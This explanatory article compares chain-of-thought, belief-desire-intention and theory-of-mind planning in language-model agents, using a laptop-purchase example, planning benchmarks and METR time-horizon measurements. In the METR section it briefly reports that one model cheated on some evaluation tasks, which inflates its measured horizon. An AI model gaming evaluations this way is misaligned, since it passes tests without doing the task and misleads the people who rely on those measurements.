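# Chain-of-thought, belief-desire-intention and theory-of-mind planning in language-model agents

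## What are the three approaches, and what does each assume?

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model, a neural network that generates text, repeatedly reads observations and chooses actions. Such programs search the web, write and run code, answer customers and make purchases. Three approaches to making the choice of action more deliberate recur across the research. In chain of thought, the model writes out intermediate reasoning before its answer or action. A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent stores what it takes to be true, what it would like, and what it has committed to doing. In theory-of-mind planning, the agent infers what people or other agents believe and want, and uses those inferences to choose an action.

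The approaches have separate origins. BDI grew out of work by philosophers and computer scientists in the 1980s on how a reasoner with limited time should act. The term "theory of mind" comes from a 1978 paper about a chimpanzee. Researchers introduced chain of thought in 2022 because language models were weak at simple arithmetic word problems, according to the graduate textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026).

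### The agent loop

Van Duijn and colleagues divide this kind of agent into the language model and a *harness*, the ordinary computer code around it. The model by itself turns a prompt into an answer and retains nothing between calls, so the harness keeps a record. It assembles the prompt, passes the chosen action to a browser or other tool, adds the result to the record and calls the model again. This cycle of observing, deciding and acting repeats without a person directing each step.

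Suppose on Monday a user tells an agent to buy a used laptop by Friday for at most $600. The agent searches a marketplace, opens a listing, writes to the seller, reads the reply, and eventually pays or moves on. It never sees the whole situation. The listing shows photographs and a price, but not the state of the battery, the lowest price the seller would accept, or the offer another buyer sent an hour ago.

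Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in a survey of reasoning in agents, describe this condition with a standard mathematical model, the partially observable Markov decision process. The environment has a state that the agent cannot observe directly. At each step the agent receives an observation, produces a reasoning trace z, and then takes an action a. All it has to go on is the history h, which consists of the observations so far and its own earlier reasoning and actions. Its policy, the rule by which it turns what it has observed into an action, splits into two factors:

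π(z, a | h) = π_reason(z | h) × π_exec(a | h, z)

The probability that the model produces reasoning z and takes action a, given the history, is the probability of z given the history times the probability of action a given both the history and z. Reasoning affects the outcome only through the second factor, so if the action does not depend on what the model wrote, even sound reasoning makes no difference.

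In this model, the agent tries to maximize its expected sum of rewards, where a discount factor between 0 and 1 shrinks each reward more the later it comes. The discount factor therefore affects the horizon, the number of steps ahead over which an action's consequences matter. With a factor of 0.5, a reward four steps away counts for about 6% as much as an immediate one, compared with about 96% at a factor of 0.99.

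The steps before buying a laptop, such as opening a listing or asking about the battery, bring no immediate gain. An agent that ranked its actions by immediate gain would have no reason to take them, and might well spend its whole budget on Monday on a laptop that does not start. It needs some way to plan, that is, to choose what to do now for its later effects.

### One purchase, three readings

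The agent finds a laptop for $580, with $40 for shipping. In its chain of thought, it adds the two and gets $620, which is $20 over the $600 budget. It can also work out that collecting the laptop in person would save the $40, or that an offer of $560 would bring the total with shipping to exactly $600. Its next action is to message the seller to ask about collection.

Chain of thought assumes that the agent can reason out its next decision from the text already in its prompt. If a shipping charge appears only on the checkout page, the agent can't work it out by reasoning and has to open the page. Liu and colleagues observe that chain-of-thought prompting and related techniques often assume a static context and a short horizon. Both assumptions are safe for a single arithmetic problem.

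By Wednesday, the agent has agreed to collect the laptop on Thursday, but a dozen new listings have appeared, and it must decide whether to go through them all. *BDI Agents* (Rao and Georgeff, 1995) describes the same difficulty in an air traffic management system that was being tested at Sydney airport. The system received wind readings only from some aircraft, at some times and places, so it needed to store beliefs about the wind everywhere else. It could not always meet all of its many objectives together, so it also needed a record of them and their priorities, which the paper calls desires. The wind could change while the system was still calculating a landing sequence, or while the aircraft were flying it.

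That last feature makes it hard to decide how often to reconsider a plan. Reconsidering at every step takes a lot of computation, and the answer may be out of date when it arrives, but a system that never reconsiders may miss a change that makes the plan fail. Rao and Georgeff addressed this by storing the chosen course of action as a separate component, the intention, and limiting how often the system reconsiders it. Bratman, Israel and Pollack had already argued for this approach in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (1988), using the example of someone who plans to attend a meeting. She need not keep weighing whether to go, so she can think about how to get there and ignore options that would make her miss it.

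In the laptop case, a BDI agent keeps a record of its goal (a laptop by Friday, for $600 or less) and its current commitment (collect this one on Thursday). It reconsiders if it learns that the laptop has gone to somebody else, but not if a new listing appears at $575. BDI assumes that goals outlast single decisions and need protection from constant reconsideration. They need it because an agent's resources are limited. Bratman and colleagues allow that an agent with unlimited computing power could perhaps work out the best action afresh at every instant, but a language-model agent needs another call to the model each time it reconsiders. Storing intentions adds very little for a task that ends after one call.

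Neither approach so far gives the buyer much help with the price. Whether an offer of $520 is a good idea depends on how soon the seller needs the money, what she thinks the laptop is worth, and whether she expects a better offer. Her lowest acceptable price is private information that the buyer doesn't have. Theory-of-mind planning tries to infer these things, and it assumes that the outcome depends on another mind. That assumption is false in a shop with fixed prices, where the buyer pays $580 whatever the cashier believes.

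### The false-belief test

Premack and Woodruff (1978) introduced the term "theory of mind" for the attribution of mental states, such as purpose or belief, to oneself and others. They called it a theory because nobody can observe such states directly, and because inferences about them can be used to predict behaviour. They tested Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee, who watched videotapes of a man struggling to reach bananas and then chose between two photographs, one of which showed a solution. She chose correctly in 21 of 24 trials. Premack and Woodruff conceded that this result alone could not establish how she did it. She might have been completing a familiar sequence of events, or picking what she would have done in the man's place.

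The false-belief test guards against the second of these explanations by giving the onlooker a fact that the other person lacks. In the best-known version, Sally puts a marble in her basket and goes out. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. The child watching must then say where Sally will look when she comes back. The right answer is the basket, but a child who relies on their own knowledge says the box. Leslie (2000) points out that a correct prediction has to take account of both Sally's desire for the marble and her belief about where it is. Without the desire, she would have no reason to look for it.

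Young children find this hard. Van Duijn and colleagues give figures for an earlier version, about a boy called Maxi whose mother moves his chocolate from one cupboard to another. No child aged three to four pointed to the right cupboard, compared with 57% of those aged four to six and 86% of those aged six to nine.

Like Sally, the laptop seller can have an outdated belief. Say the manufacturer cut the price of its new model this morning, and similar used machines now sell for $500. The agent has read the news, but the seller hasn't. If the agent reasons only from its own knowledge, it will predict that she will accept $500. If it also keeps track of what she believes, it will predict that she will refuse, and may send her the announcement before making an offer.

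### Orders of theory of mind

Researchers call the number of such attributions nested in a thought its order. In an example from *Syntactic Recursion Facilitates and Working Memory Predicts Recursive Theory of Mind*, a psychological study, David's thought that there is a newspaper on the table is zero-order because it concerns only the world. His thought that Jessica knows this is first-order, and his thought that Jack believes that Jessica knows it is second-order. Children begin to pass spoken first-order tests at around four and take another one to three years to pass second-order ones, according to *Five-Year-Olds' Systematic Errors in Second-Order False Belief Tasks*. Adults have limits too, and Premack and Woodruff thought that about four levels of embedding were enough to make people uncomfortable.

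The buyer's belief "this laptop is worth $500" is zero-order. "She thinks it is worth $580, so she will refuse $500" is first-order. "She thinks I am in a hurry, so she expects me to raise my offer" is second-order, and it gives the buyer a good reason not to mention Friday.

*Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) defines orders of theory of mind recursively for agents that have to act on their predictions. An agent of order 0 treats its partner as part of the environment. An agent of any higher order k assumes its partner is of order k − 1 and predicts the partner's action on that basis. For example, an agent of order 2 assumes that its partner is predicting the agent's own action and takes the agent to be of order 0. The paper stops at k = 2, partly because people typically reason no further than that.

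This definition differs from the psychologists'. What the paper calls a first-order belief is a predicted action, while in the newspaper example it is an attribution of knowledge. A program could predict the seller's refusal by counting how often sellers have refused similar offers, without representing anything she believes. A higher order is also not always better. An agent that assumes its partner is reasoning about it has the wrong model if the partner is not.

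### How the three relate

Chain of thought, BDI and theory of mind are different kinds of things rather than direct alternatives. Chain of thought is a way of producing intermediate text, which can be about anything. BDI is a control structure that determines what the agent keeps from one step to the next and when it reconsiders a decision. Theory of mind is a choice to model the other party.

BDI and theory of mind are easy to confuse because both deal with beliefs, desires and intentions. A BDI agent has its own, while theory of mind means attributing them to someone else, so a prompt that tells the model to list the seller's beliefs, desires and intentions is a theory-of-mind prompt. The terms also imply less about a BDI agent than they seem to. For Rao and Georgeff, the belief component could be a variable, a database or a set of logical expressions. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025),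 which compares language-model agents with older designs, says it is relatively clear that language models have no beliefs or desires in the human sense, but still finds BDI useful for structuring what they do.

One agent can use all three approaches. On Tuesday, before any deal, the seller writes that another buyer has offered $570. The harness puts the stored goal, beliefs and current intention into the prompt along with her message. The model then writes a chain of thought, in which it considers whether she really has another buyer or wants to hurry this one, and works out that $570 with collection in person fits the budget. The agent matches the offer, waits or ends the negotiation, and the harness updates the record.

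Published systems already combine the approaches this way. *Contemporary Agent Technology* describes NatBDI, in which a language model updates the beliefs and selects the intentions within a BDI cycle. The survey *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025) covers work that generates an agent's plans by chain of thought, and other work that builds a theory of mind by causal learning and plans with it. The social simulation survey *From Individual to Society* (Mou, Ding and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "empathetic planning" for inferring others' behaviour and emotions before acting. It describes this as a use of chain-of-thought reasoning, which would make theory-of-mind planning a chain of thought about others.

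The overlap complicates any experiment on whether theory of mind helps. If an agent that writes about the seller before acting negotiates better deals than an agent that writes nothing, the cause could be the extra text or its focus on another mind. A fairer comparison lets the second agent reason at about the same length, without directing it to think about the seller.

People often label chain-of-thought "single-step", BDI "long-horizon" and theory-of-mind planning "perspective-taking", but these labels are only approximate. A BDI agent can hold an intention for two minutes, and a buyer may need the seller's perspective for one message or for a week of bargaining. A chain of thought can set out a schedule from Monday to Friday, but the model retains nothing between calls, so the schedule guides the agent on Wednesday only if the harness has kept it and put it back into the prompt.

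## How does chain-of-thought planning choose an action, and how far ahead can it see?

Wei and colleagues introduced chain of thought in 2022 without changing the model. They put a few solved problems into the prompt with the working written out, and the model followed the pattern, writing out its own working before it answered. Each word a language model produces depends on everything it has written so far, so it could do a sum in one sentence and use the result in the next.

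Reasoning cannot supply a fact that is missing from the prompt, such as a shipping charge shown only at checkout. In ReAct, which Yao and colleagues introduced later in 2022, the model alternates between thoughts, actions and observations. It can therefore note that the charge is missing, open the checkout page and read it there. The thought is added to the history, where it can influence later thoughts and actions, but it changes nothing on the marketplace itself.

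In the notation of the previous section, with o for an observation, step t of the loop runs as follows, where ~ means "sampled from":

z_t ~ p(z | h_t)

a_t ~ p(a | h_t, z_t)

h_{t+1} = (h_t, z_t, a_t, o_{t+1})

The first two lines are the two factors of the policy, in the order in which the model samples them. Adding up over all the thoughts it might have written gives the overall chance of an action:

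p(a | h) = Σ_z p(z | h) × p(a | h, z)

Suppose the model has a 70% chance of writing a thought about the price and a 30% chance of writing one about the battery. It makes an offer 80% of the time after a thought about the price, but only 10% of the time after one about the battery. Its overall chance of making an offer is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.59. If the model writes about the battery more often, it will make fewer offers, even though its chance of making an offer after each kind of thought stays the same.

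Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 are trained with large-scale reinforcement learning. The model writes many chains of thought, and training makes those that end in a correct answer or a finished task more likely. Because the reward comes at the end, an early thought gets credit for results that come much later.

The formulas do not specify how far ahead the agent plans in a thought. A thought can be a remark that a listing seems cheap or a comparison of two ways to spend the week.

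### Foresight before the words are written

A model might also plan ahead without writing the plan down. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for such plans in the hidden states, the numbers a model computes internally at each word. They trained a small add-on network to predict the final answer, the next few words, and the total length of the reasoning from those numbers. They used Qwen3-32B, an open-weight reasoning model, and a smaller Qwen2.5 model that they had trained by reinforcement learning on the test tasks.

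In one task, the model had to say whether a digit occurs an even or odd number of times in a sequence, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. For the smaller model, the add-on network's probability of reading the right answer was 0.49 to 0.51 just after the fourth-last, third-last and second-last digits. It jumped to 0.97 after the last digit, and to 0.94 for Qwen3-32B. The network also predicted wording only a short way ahead. Its five best guesses included the actual word more than half the time for the next two words, and less often after that.

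On common-sense questions, the hidden states did hold an early hint of the answer. But the hint was less accurate than the answer the model gave when told to reply at once, so Xu and colleagues interpret it as a rough impression rather than the result of a plan. When the hint was strong, they let Qwen3-32B skip its chain of thought. This removed 16.2% of the chains on common-sense questions and none on the digit-counting task, and average accuracy fell by 0.03 points.

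When one add-on network fails to read the answer in this way, the answer may still have been there. *The Depth Ceiling* (2026) examines planning without written reasoning on star-shaped graphs, where a model has to find the path to a target. It cites earlier work in which models learned to look many steps ahead internally once their training included easy, short cases alongside the hard ones, which suggests that the architecture is not the obstacle. Still, for the Qwen models on tasks that need several dependent steps, most of the lookahead seems to happen in the written reasoning, so an agent built on one of these models has to write its lookahead down.

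### Reasoning as a greedy choice

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, argue that even written reasoning is usually short-sighted. They treat it as a greedy policy, one that gives each available action a score for how good it looks now and takes the highest:

π_greedy(s) = argmax_a û(s, a)

Here s is the current state and û(s, a) is the score of action a in that state. The agent sees the whole state, and each action always has the same result in a given state, so any failure must come from how the agent chooses.

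Suppose action A is worth 0.9 now and leads to a state with nothing more to gain. Action B is worth 0.4 now and leads to a state where the next action is worth 1.0. A greedy agent that scores actions by immediate gain compares 0.9 with 0.4, takes A, and finishes with 0.9. An agent that looks one step further compares 0.9 + 0 with 0.4 + 1.0, takes B, and finishes with 1.4.

Wang and colleagues prove three propositions about traps like this one. Their result on greedy choice applies to any score that ranks one action above another in some state. For any number M, there is an environment of two or more steps in which the greedy agent gets a total reward of 0 and the best policy gets at least M. In the environment used for the proof, neither action gives an immediate reward. The action with the higher score leads to no later reward, while the other leads to a state where the only available action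 gives a reward of M.

A natural remedy is to keep several options open. Beam search does this by extending a fixed number of partial plans side by side, keeping those with the highest scores so far. But no fixed number is large enough. With a beam of eight, nine actions that look like A are enough to push B off the list at the first step, before the search reaches what follows B.

The third proposition concerns lookahead. There are environments in which every policy of the kinds above earns nothing, while an agent that simulates one step beyond each candidate action does as well as possible. Deeper traps defeat deeper lookahead, though, as Wang and colleagues show in an appendix. If an agent counts rewards over only k steps in a task of H steps, and no single reward exceeds R_max, its shortfall in the worst case is at least

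R_max × ⌊(H − 1) / (k + 1)⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. In a task of 21 steps, an agent that counts three steps of rewards can miss five rewards of the maximum size. (The appendix counts the candidate action's own reward as step one, so the "one-step" lookahead of the third proposition would be k = 2 here.)

These are all worst-case results. The proofs fix the score first, then choose an environment that puts the largest reward behind an action the score doesn't prefer. Wang and colleagues state that they don't assume the score reflects future return. If it does, the trap disappears. Define Q*(s, a) as the reward for taking action a in state s plus the best total reward the agent can obtain afterwards. In the example, Q* is 0.9 for A and 1.4 for B, so an agent that takes the action with the highest Q* chooses B without simulating anything. An experienced buyer who passes over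 a laptop with no photograph of its screen is using a similar score, because the buyer's judgment already accounts for the trouble that tends to follow.

The propositions also give the competing policies different information. The lookahead agent simulates with the environment's true rules and rewards, while the greedy agent has only its score. A language model's score depends on its input. If the prompt fully describes the environment, moving the prize changes the prompt and may well change the score. If the prompt doesn't mention the prize, an agent without a simulator can't look ahead to it either.

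### The knowledge-graph experiments and FLARE

Wang and colleagues tested whether real models fall into such traps on knowledge graphs, which are databases that store facts as links between things. To find where the director of *Jaws* was born, an agent starts at the film, follows the "director" link to Steven Spielberg, and then follows "place of birth" to Cincinnati. A link for filming locations would look relevant to a question beginning with "where", but it leads to Martha's Vineyard.

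The agent always received part of the graph containing a valid path to the answer. The main diagnosis used Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from 2024, and varied only the strategy for choosing links. The single-step agent followed the best-scoring link, beam search kept eight partial paths, and the lookahead agent simulated two steps.

Wang and colleagues then added a method of their own, FLARE, which is a form of Monte Carlo tree search, the technique behind strong game-playing programs. At each decision, a language model proposes up to eight actions. FLARE runs 16 simulations of up to three steps each, and within a simulation it extends the branch with the highest value of

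Q(s, a) + c × √( log N(s) / (N(s, a) + 1) )

Q(s, a) is the average result of earlier simulations that took action a in state s. N(s) and N(s, a) count how often simulations have visited the state and tried the action, so the second term favours actions that simulations have tried less often. The constant c, set at 1.4, controls the strength of that preference. A language model grades each simulated path as a whole by comparing it with others, and FLARE assigns the grade to every action along the path. FLARE then takes the action with the highest average from the current state, observes the new state and plans again.

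The strategies compare as follows on ComplexWebQuestions, which had the lowest accuracy of the three datasets. Accuracy is averaged over four models and two agent frameworks.

| Strategy | Accuracy | Takes a trap at the first step | Average step of first error | Recovers after first error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single step | 59.8% | 56.3% | 1.6 | 5.2% |
| Beam search | 63.3% | 72.4% | 2.0 | 11.1% |
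| Lookahead | 66.5% | 24.7% | 2.8 | 21.4% |
| FLARE | 71.8% | 17.8% | 3.4 | 29.6% |

FLARE sometimes made up for a much weaker model. In one framework, Llama 3.1 8B with FLARE reached 73.9%, against 68.6% for GPT-4o choosing step by step. In the other, the two were nearly level, at 58.1% and 58.2%. FLARE uses more computation for each decision, but it also did better when total computation was comparable, and the single-step agent gained almost nothing from more computation. FLARE's failures usually came from looping or stopping too early, rather than from a bad first move.

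Wang and colleagues labelled an action a trap if it ranked near the top by the step-by-step score but led somewhere much worse than an alternative. A policy that follows that score will therefore take traps often, more or less by definition. Beam search took even more traps than the single-step agent and still answered more questions correctly, so the trap rate is not a reliable guide to the outcome. Accuracy is better evidence, and simple lookahead improved it by 6.7 points over single-step choice. FLARE's further 5.3-point gain is harder to interpret, because FLARE also replaced the sum of step scores with a language model's judgement of whole paths.

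The tasks are also short for a study of long horizons, since questions in ComplexWebQuestions typically take two to four links. The single-step agent had to pick the link with the best local score, so the experiments show how greedy choice hurts performance, but they don't test the assumption that chain of thought amounts to greedy choice. None of the models in the graph experiments (two sizes of Llama, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o) is a reasoning model.

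Another experiment comes closer to testing that assumption. In ALFWorld, a simulated household in text, an agent has to find objects and put them in the right places, and some mistakes can't be undone. Over 200 tasks, ReAct succeeded in 61.3% and ReAct with FLARE in 77.8%. A policy that Wang and colleagues list as trained by reinforcement learning and thinking before it acts reached 77.4%, a difference of less than one task from ReAct with FLARE. Their explanation is that reinforcement learning does the planning in advance and stores it in the model's parameters, but that the policy doesn't revise earlier decisions by explicit search during the task. Even without that search, training closed nearly all of the gap that they attribute to the lack of planning.

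### Lookahead on the page

A chain of thought can do the comparison that the greedy agent skips. Facing A and B, a model may write that A gives 0.9 and then nothing, whereas B gives 0.4 and then 1.0. Suppose it writes this with probability q, writes "A looks best" the rest of the time, and acts on whatever it wrote. Its expected total is

1.4q + 0.9(1 − q) = 0.9 + 0.5q

So the same ReAct loop can be greedy (q = 0), fully forward-looking (q = 1), or somewhere in between, depending on what the model tends to write. The forecast also has to be right. If the 1.0 follows B only with probability p, B is worth 0.4 + p on average and beats A only when p is above 0.5. A model that reasons in text has to rely on its own predictions, whereas FLARE could simulate on the actual graph.

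Classical planning problems test this directly, since the prompt contains everything the model needs for an accurate forecast. A file in a formal language lists the objects, the starting position, the goal, and what each action requires and changes. The model must write a complete plan, which a separate program checks. Language models did badly at this for several years. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested models without tools on 360 new tasks in eight domains from a recent planning competition. GPT-3.5 solved none and GPT-4.1 solved 20. GPT-5, a reasoning model, solved 205, and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245. The best specialized planning program solved 234, with half an hour for each task.

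Corrêa and colleagues then replaced every name with a random string, so that words like "truck" or "drive" could give no hint. The renaming doesn't affect the planning programs. Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231 tasks, while GPT-5 fell to 152. Gemini's written reasoning often identified a familiar puzzle behind the strings, which could mean that it was drawing on solutions from its training data. But it did this in only four of the domains. In the four where it never identified the puzzle, it solved just seven fewer tasks in total than with the original names.

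Some of the valid plans ran to more than 200 steps, and one by GPT-5 had 1,729, but a long plan doesn't always require looking far ahead. In Blocksworld, where the task is to rearrange stacks of blocks, Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the required stacks from the bottom, a method in which almost no step depends on foresight. Sokoban requires more foresight because a box pushed into a corner stays there, and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 15 of 45 tasks while the best program solved 22. But in Floortile, where robots paint a floor and can block themselves by painting in the wrong order, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 25 tasks and the best program solved 21. Picking whichever step looks best at the moment would rarely work in Floortile, so the model must have used a better method at least some of the time.

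PlanBench, the benchmark behind many of the earlier negative results, is much easier than the tasks Corrêa and colleagues use. They note that its Blocksworld tasks have at most five blocks and need at most 16 steps, while theirs have up to 477 blocks. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), Gemini 3 Flash averaged about 97% on four PlanBench datasets, and a pipeline that uses formal planning barely improved its score. The pipeline helped other models more. It raised GPT-5 mini from 76.6% to 91.6%, and GPT-5.4 improved greatly, reaching 100% on three of the four datasets.

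Spatial planning remains harder for models than spatial reasoning. *MindTopo* (2026) tests models on topology (properties such as connection and enclosure) and scores reasoning and planning tasks separately. Every model did worse at planning, including GPT-6 Astra, which had the best averages, with 59.5% on reasoning and 49.8% on planning. So Wang and colleagues are right that the two abilities can differ, but the best model's gap of about ten points is much smaller than the collapse their propositions describe.

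### How long a task can agents finish?

Unlike planning puzzles, most work does not come with all the facts stated at the start. The most widely used measurements of longer work come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured in hours of a human expert's time, at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the agent runs or how many steps ahead it looks.

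Time horizons, the lengths of tasks models can finish as measured by how long they take a person, have grown very quickly. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) puts OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) gives about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 for Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated the measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, using a suite that includes much longer tasks. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reports the main result, which is that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

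The estimates for individual models are rough. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some tasks, and according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* its horizon was 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure and above 270 hours if it counts as success. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that plausible errors in the human times could change a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

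Even allowing for this uncertainty, agents that act one step at a time need not collapse on long tasks. METR runs its agents in loops such as ReAct, Codex and Claude Code, where a model thinks, acts and reads the result. Wang and colleagues found errors under step-by-step choice "effectively irreversible", but errors in software are usually reversible because an agent can run the tests, read the error message and restore the file. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes. METR's example of a typical multi-hour task is debugging a complex system where each fix reveals new problems. Nobody could plan that work from the start, but an agent may be able to do it by checking its work after every step.

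GPT-5's results also suggest that what a task demands matters more than its number of steps. The model had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each step carried the same small risk of a fatal error, most tasks of similar length should have had middling success rates.

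But METR's tasks are tidier than most work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with data that OpenAI and Google have published about their own use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as those on real work at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on actual tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

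The November update also included tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports one in which models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Poor foresight could explain this result, but so could poor taste or missing context, and these tests can't show which was responsible. The result does fit the idea that agents rely on feedback, because an agent can correct a bad step only if it finds out that the step was bad, and automatic tests don't detect a weak research design.

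### What "single-step" still describes

The label accurately describes how these agents commit to actions. A ReAct agent chooses one action, carries it out and sees the result before choosing the next. FLARE does the same by design, because a three-step forecast is too unreliable to follow without checking the result of each step.

"Single-step" also accurately describes what the loop guarantees. ReAct doesn't require a thought to compare outcomes, and it doesn't check the forecast if one does. A reasoning model is more likely to make such comparisons, which raises q in the formula above, but a tree search makes them every time. The label is wrong about how far ahead an agent built on a current model can see, at least when the facts are in the prompt.

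The missing guarantee matters more when a mistake would do more harm. In the laptop example, a badly worded search means one more call to the model, whereas paying a dishonest seller may lose the buyer the whole $600. If the harness requires a written comparison of outcomes anywhere, it should be just before the agent pays.

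## How does a belief-desire-intention agent keep to a goal, and what does a language model add?

An agent in a ReAct loop can reconsider any decision at any step. If the laptop agent has agreed to pay $580 and a listing then appears at $575, whether it keeps the agreement depends only on the model's next thought. A BDI agent protects the agreement by storing it as an intention.

This view of intention comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman. *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (Rao and Georgeff, 1991) credits him with a convincing argument that intentions have a role of their own, whereas most philosophical theories reduce them to beliefs and desires. A buyer with $600 can want two laptops that together cost $1,100 while she decides between them. Once she intends to buy one, she stops weighing the choice unless something gives her a reason to reconsider.

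*Persistence, Intention, and Commitment* (Cohen and Levesque, 1990) builds a logic that covers three roles Bratman gave to intentions. An intention sets a problem to solve and rules out conflicting plans, as in the earlier meeting example. It also leads the agent to track whether it is succeeding, so a buyer whose bus doesn't come looks for another way to reach the seller.

A buyer who has committed to one laptop and stopped comparing will sometimes miss a better one. Bratman defends such commitment by arguing that, when time for thinking is limited, a habit of mostly not reconsidering can lead to better results overall, even if it sometimes leads to worse ones.

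### Belief, goal and intention worlds

Rao and Georgeff's 1991 model represents each attitude by a set of possible worlds. Each world is a tree whose branches are the choices open to the agent as time passes. If the agent is unsure of a fact, it has several trees, one for each way the fact might turn out.

Suppose that on Tuesday the agent doesn't know whether the seller would accept an offer of $560 plus $40 for shipping. In one belief world she accepts, and in the other she sells to somebody else. Both worlds also have a branch in which the agent pays $580 and collects the laptop. The goal worlds contain only the branches that end with a laptop by Friday for at most $600. Both branches remain in the first world, but only collection remains in the second. The agent then chooses among the remaining branches, and the intention worlds contain only the ones it has chosen. An agent intends whatever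 is true in all its intention worlds, so if it chooses collection in both, it intends to collect.

Under these rules, an agent can intend an outcome only if the outcome is one of its goals, and an outcome can be a goal only if the agent believes it is possible. But the agent need not adopt as a goal everything it believes will happen. In Rao and Georgeff's example, a patient is certain that having a tooth filled will hurt, yet intends the filling without intending the pain. The logic permits this because a goal world doesn't have to match any belief world, so one painless goal world is enough to keep pain from being a goal. Likewise, the laptop agent expects to spend $580 but doesn't intend the spending for its own sake. If the seller gave the laptop away, the agent wouldn't look for another way to spend the money.

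The belief-desire-intention model also separates trying from succeeding. An agent that intends a single action will attempt it, but the environment determines whether it succeeds. A failed attempt has different consequences from no attempt, as Rao and Georgeff illustrate with a thief who bungles a bank robbery. A milder example is a refused offer, after which the seller knows what the buyer hoped to pay.

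### The working loop

No program could run this logic directly, because the agent would have to believe every logical consequence of its beliefs, with no limit on how long proving them could take. Rao and Georgeff's 1995 paper describes the compromises behind two working systems, the Procedural Reasoning System (PRS), which researchers at SRI International developed in the 1980s, and its successor, dMARS.

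The systems store only simple facts about the present, without "or" or "if". A laptop agent of this kind could record that the seller offers collection, but not that she will either accept $560 or include a charger. The systems use a library of plans that programmers write in advance, rather than working out plans from scratch. Each plan has a triggering event, a precondition, and a body of steps. An intention is a stack of partly completed plans, with the overall goal at the bottom and the current step at the top.

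AgentSpeak, a programming language that Rao introduced in 1996, expresses each plan as a rule. Battistini (2025), in *Exploiting GenAI for Plan Generation in BDI Agents*, writes the general form as

E : C ← A1; …; An

When event E occurs and the agent's beliefs satisfy the context C, the agent may carry out steps A1 to An. A step can be an action, such as lifting an aircraft's flaps, or a subgoal, such as obtaining landing permission, to use the examples in *Reasoning about Agent Programs using ATL-like Logics* (2012). The agent chooses a plan for a subgoal only when it reaches it, so the choice can reflect conditions at that moment. A rule for a seller who backs out might be

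+withdrawn(X) : agreed(X) & time_left ← −agreed(X); !find_laptop

If the agent has agreed to buy item X but comes to believe that the seller has withdrawn it, and the agent still has time, it deletes the agreement from its beliefs and adopts the subgoal of finding a laptop.

Now suppose the seller writes on Wednesday evening that her brother wants the laptop after all. From bottom to top, the agent's stack holds the goal of getting a laptop by Friday, the plan for buying this one, and the step of collecting it on Thursday. The message arrives as an event, and the agent updates its beliefs to record that this laptop is no longer available. The agent can no longer collect it, so it drops the plan. The goal is still achievable, so it stays on the stack.

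In the next cycle, the agent generates options by finding plans whose trigger and context fit the new situation. It could ask the seller to reconsider, write to the owner of the $575 laptop, or order one from a shop. It filters out the shop, because delivery on Monday is too late, and the seller, because she has promised her laptop to her brother and is unlikely to change her mind. The agent commits to the $575 laptop and takes a plan from the library, which is to ask whether the laptop is available, ask about the battery, and agree on a time. It carries out only the first step before it checks for new events. If the owner replies that the laptop has just been sold, the agent can drop this plan too.

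This loop has no lookahead. The question about the battery comes before the agreement because a programmer foresaw the problem and wrote the plan in that order. BDI's reputation for handling long horizons therefore comes from its persistence. A BDI agent can pursue a badly designed plan for a week, while a language model using chain-of-thought might identify the flaw early but fail to retain it.

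Keeping plans in a library lets programmers add a plan for a special case without changing the others. Rao and Georgeff report that when developers of an air-combat simulator replaced rules written in FORTRAN with plans, the time needed to change the pilots' tactics fell from two months to less than a day.

### When may the agent give up?

A commitment strategy is the rule that says when an agent drops an intention. Rao and Georgeff define three in their 1991 paper. The strictest is blind commitment:

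INTEND(inevitable ◇φ) → inevitable [ INTEND(inevitable ◇φ) U BEL(φ) ]

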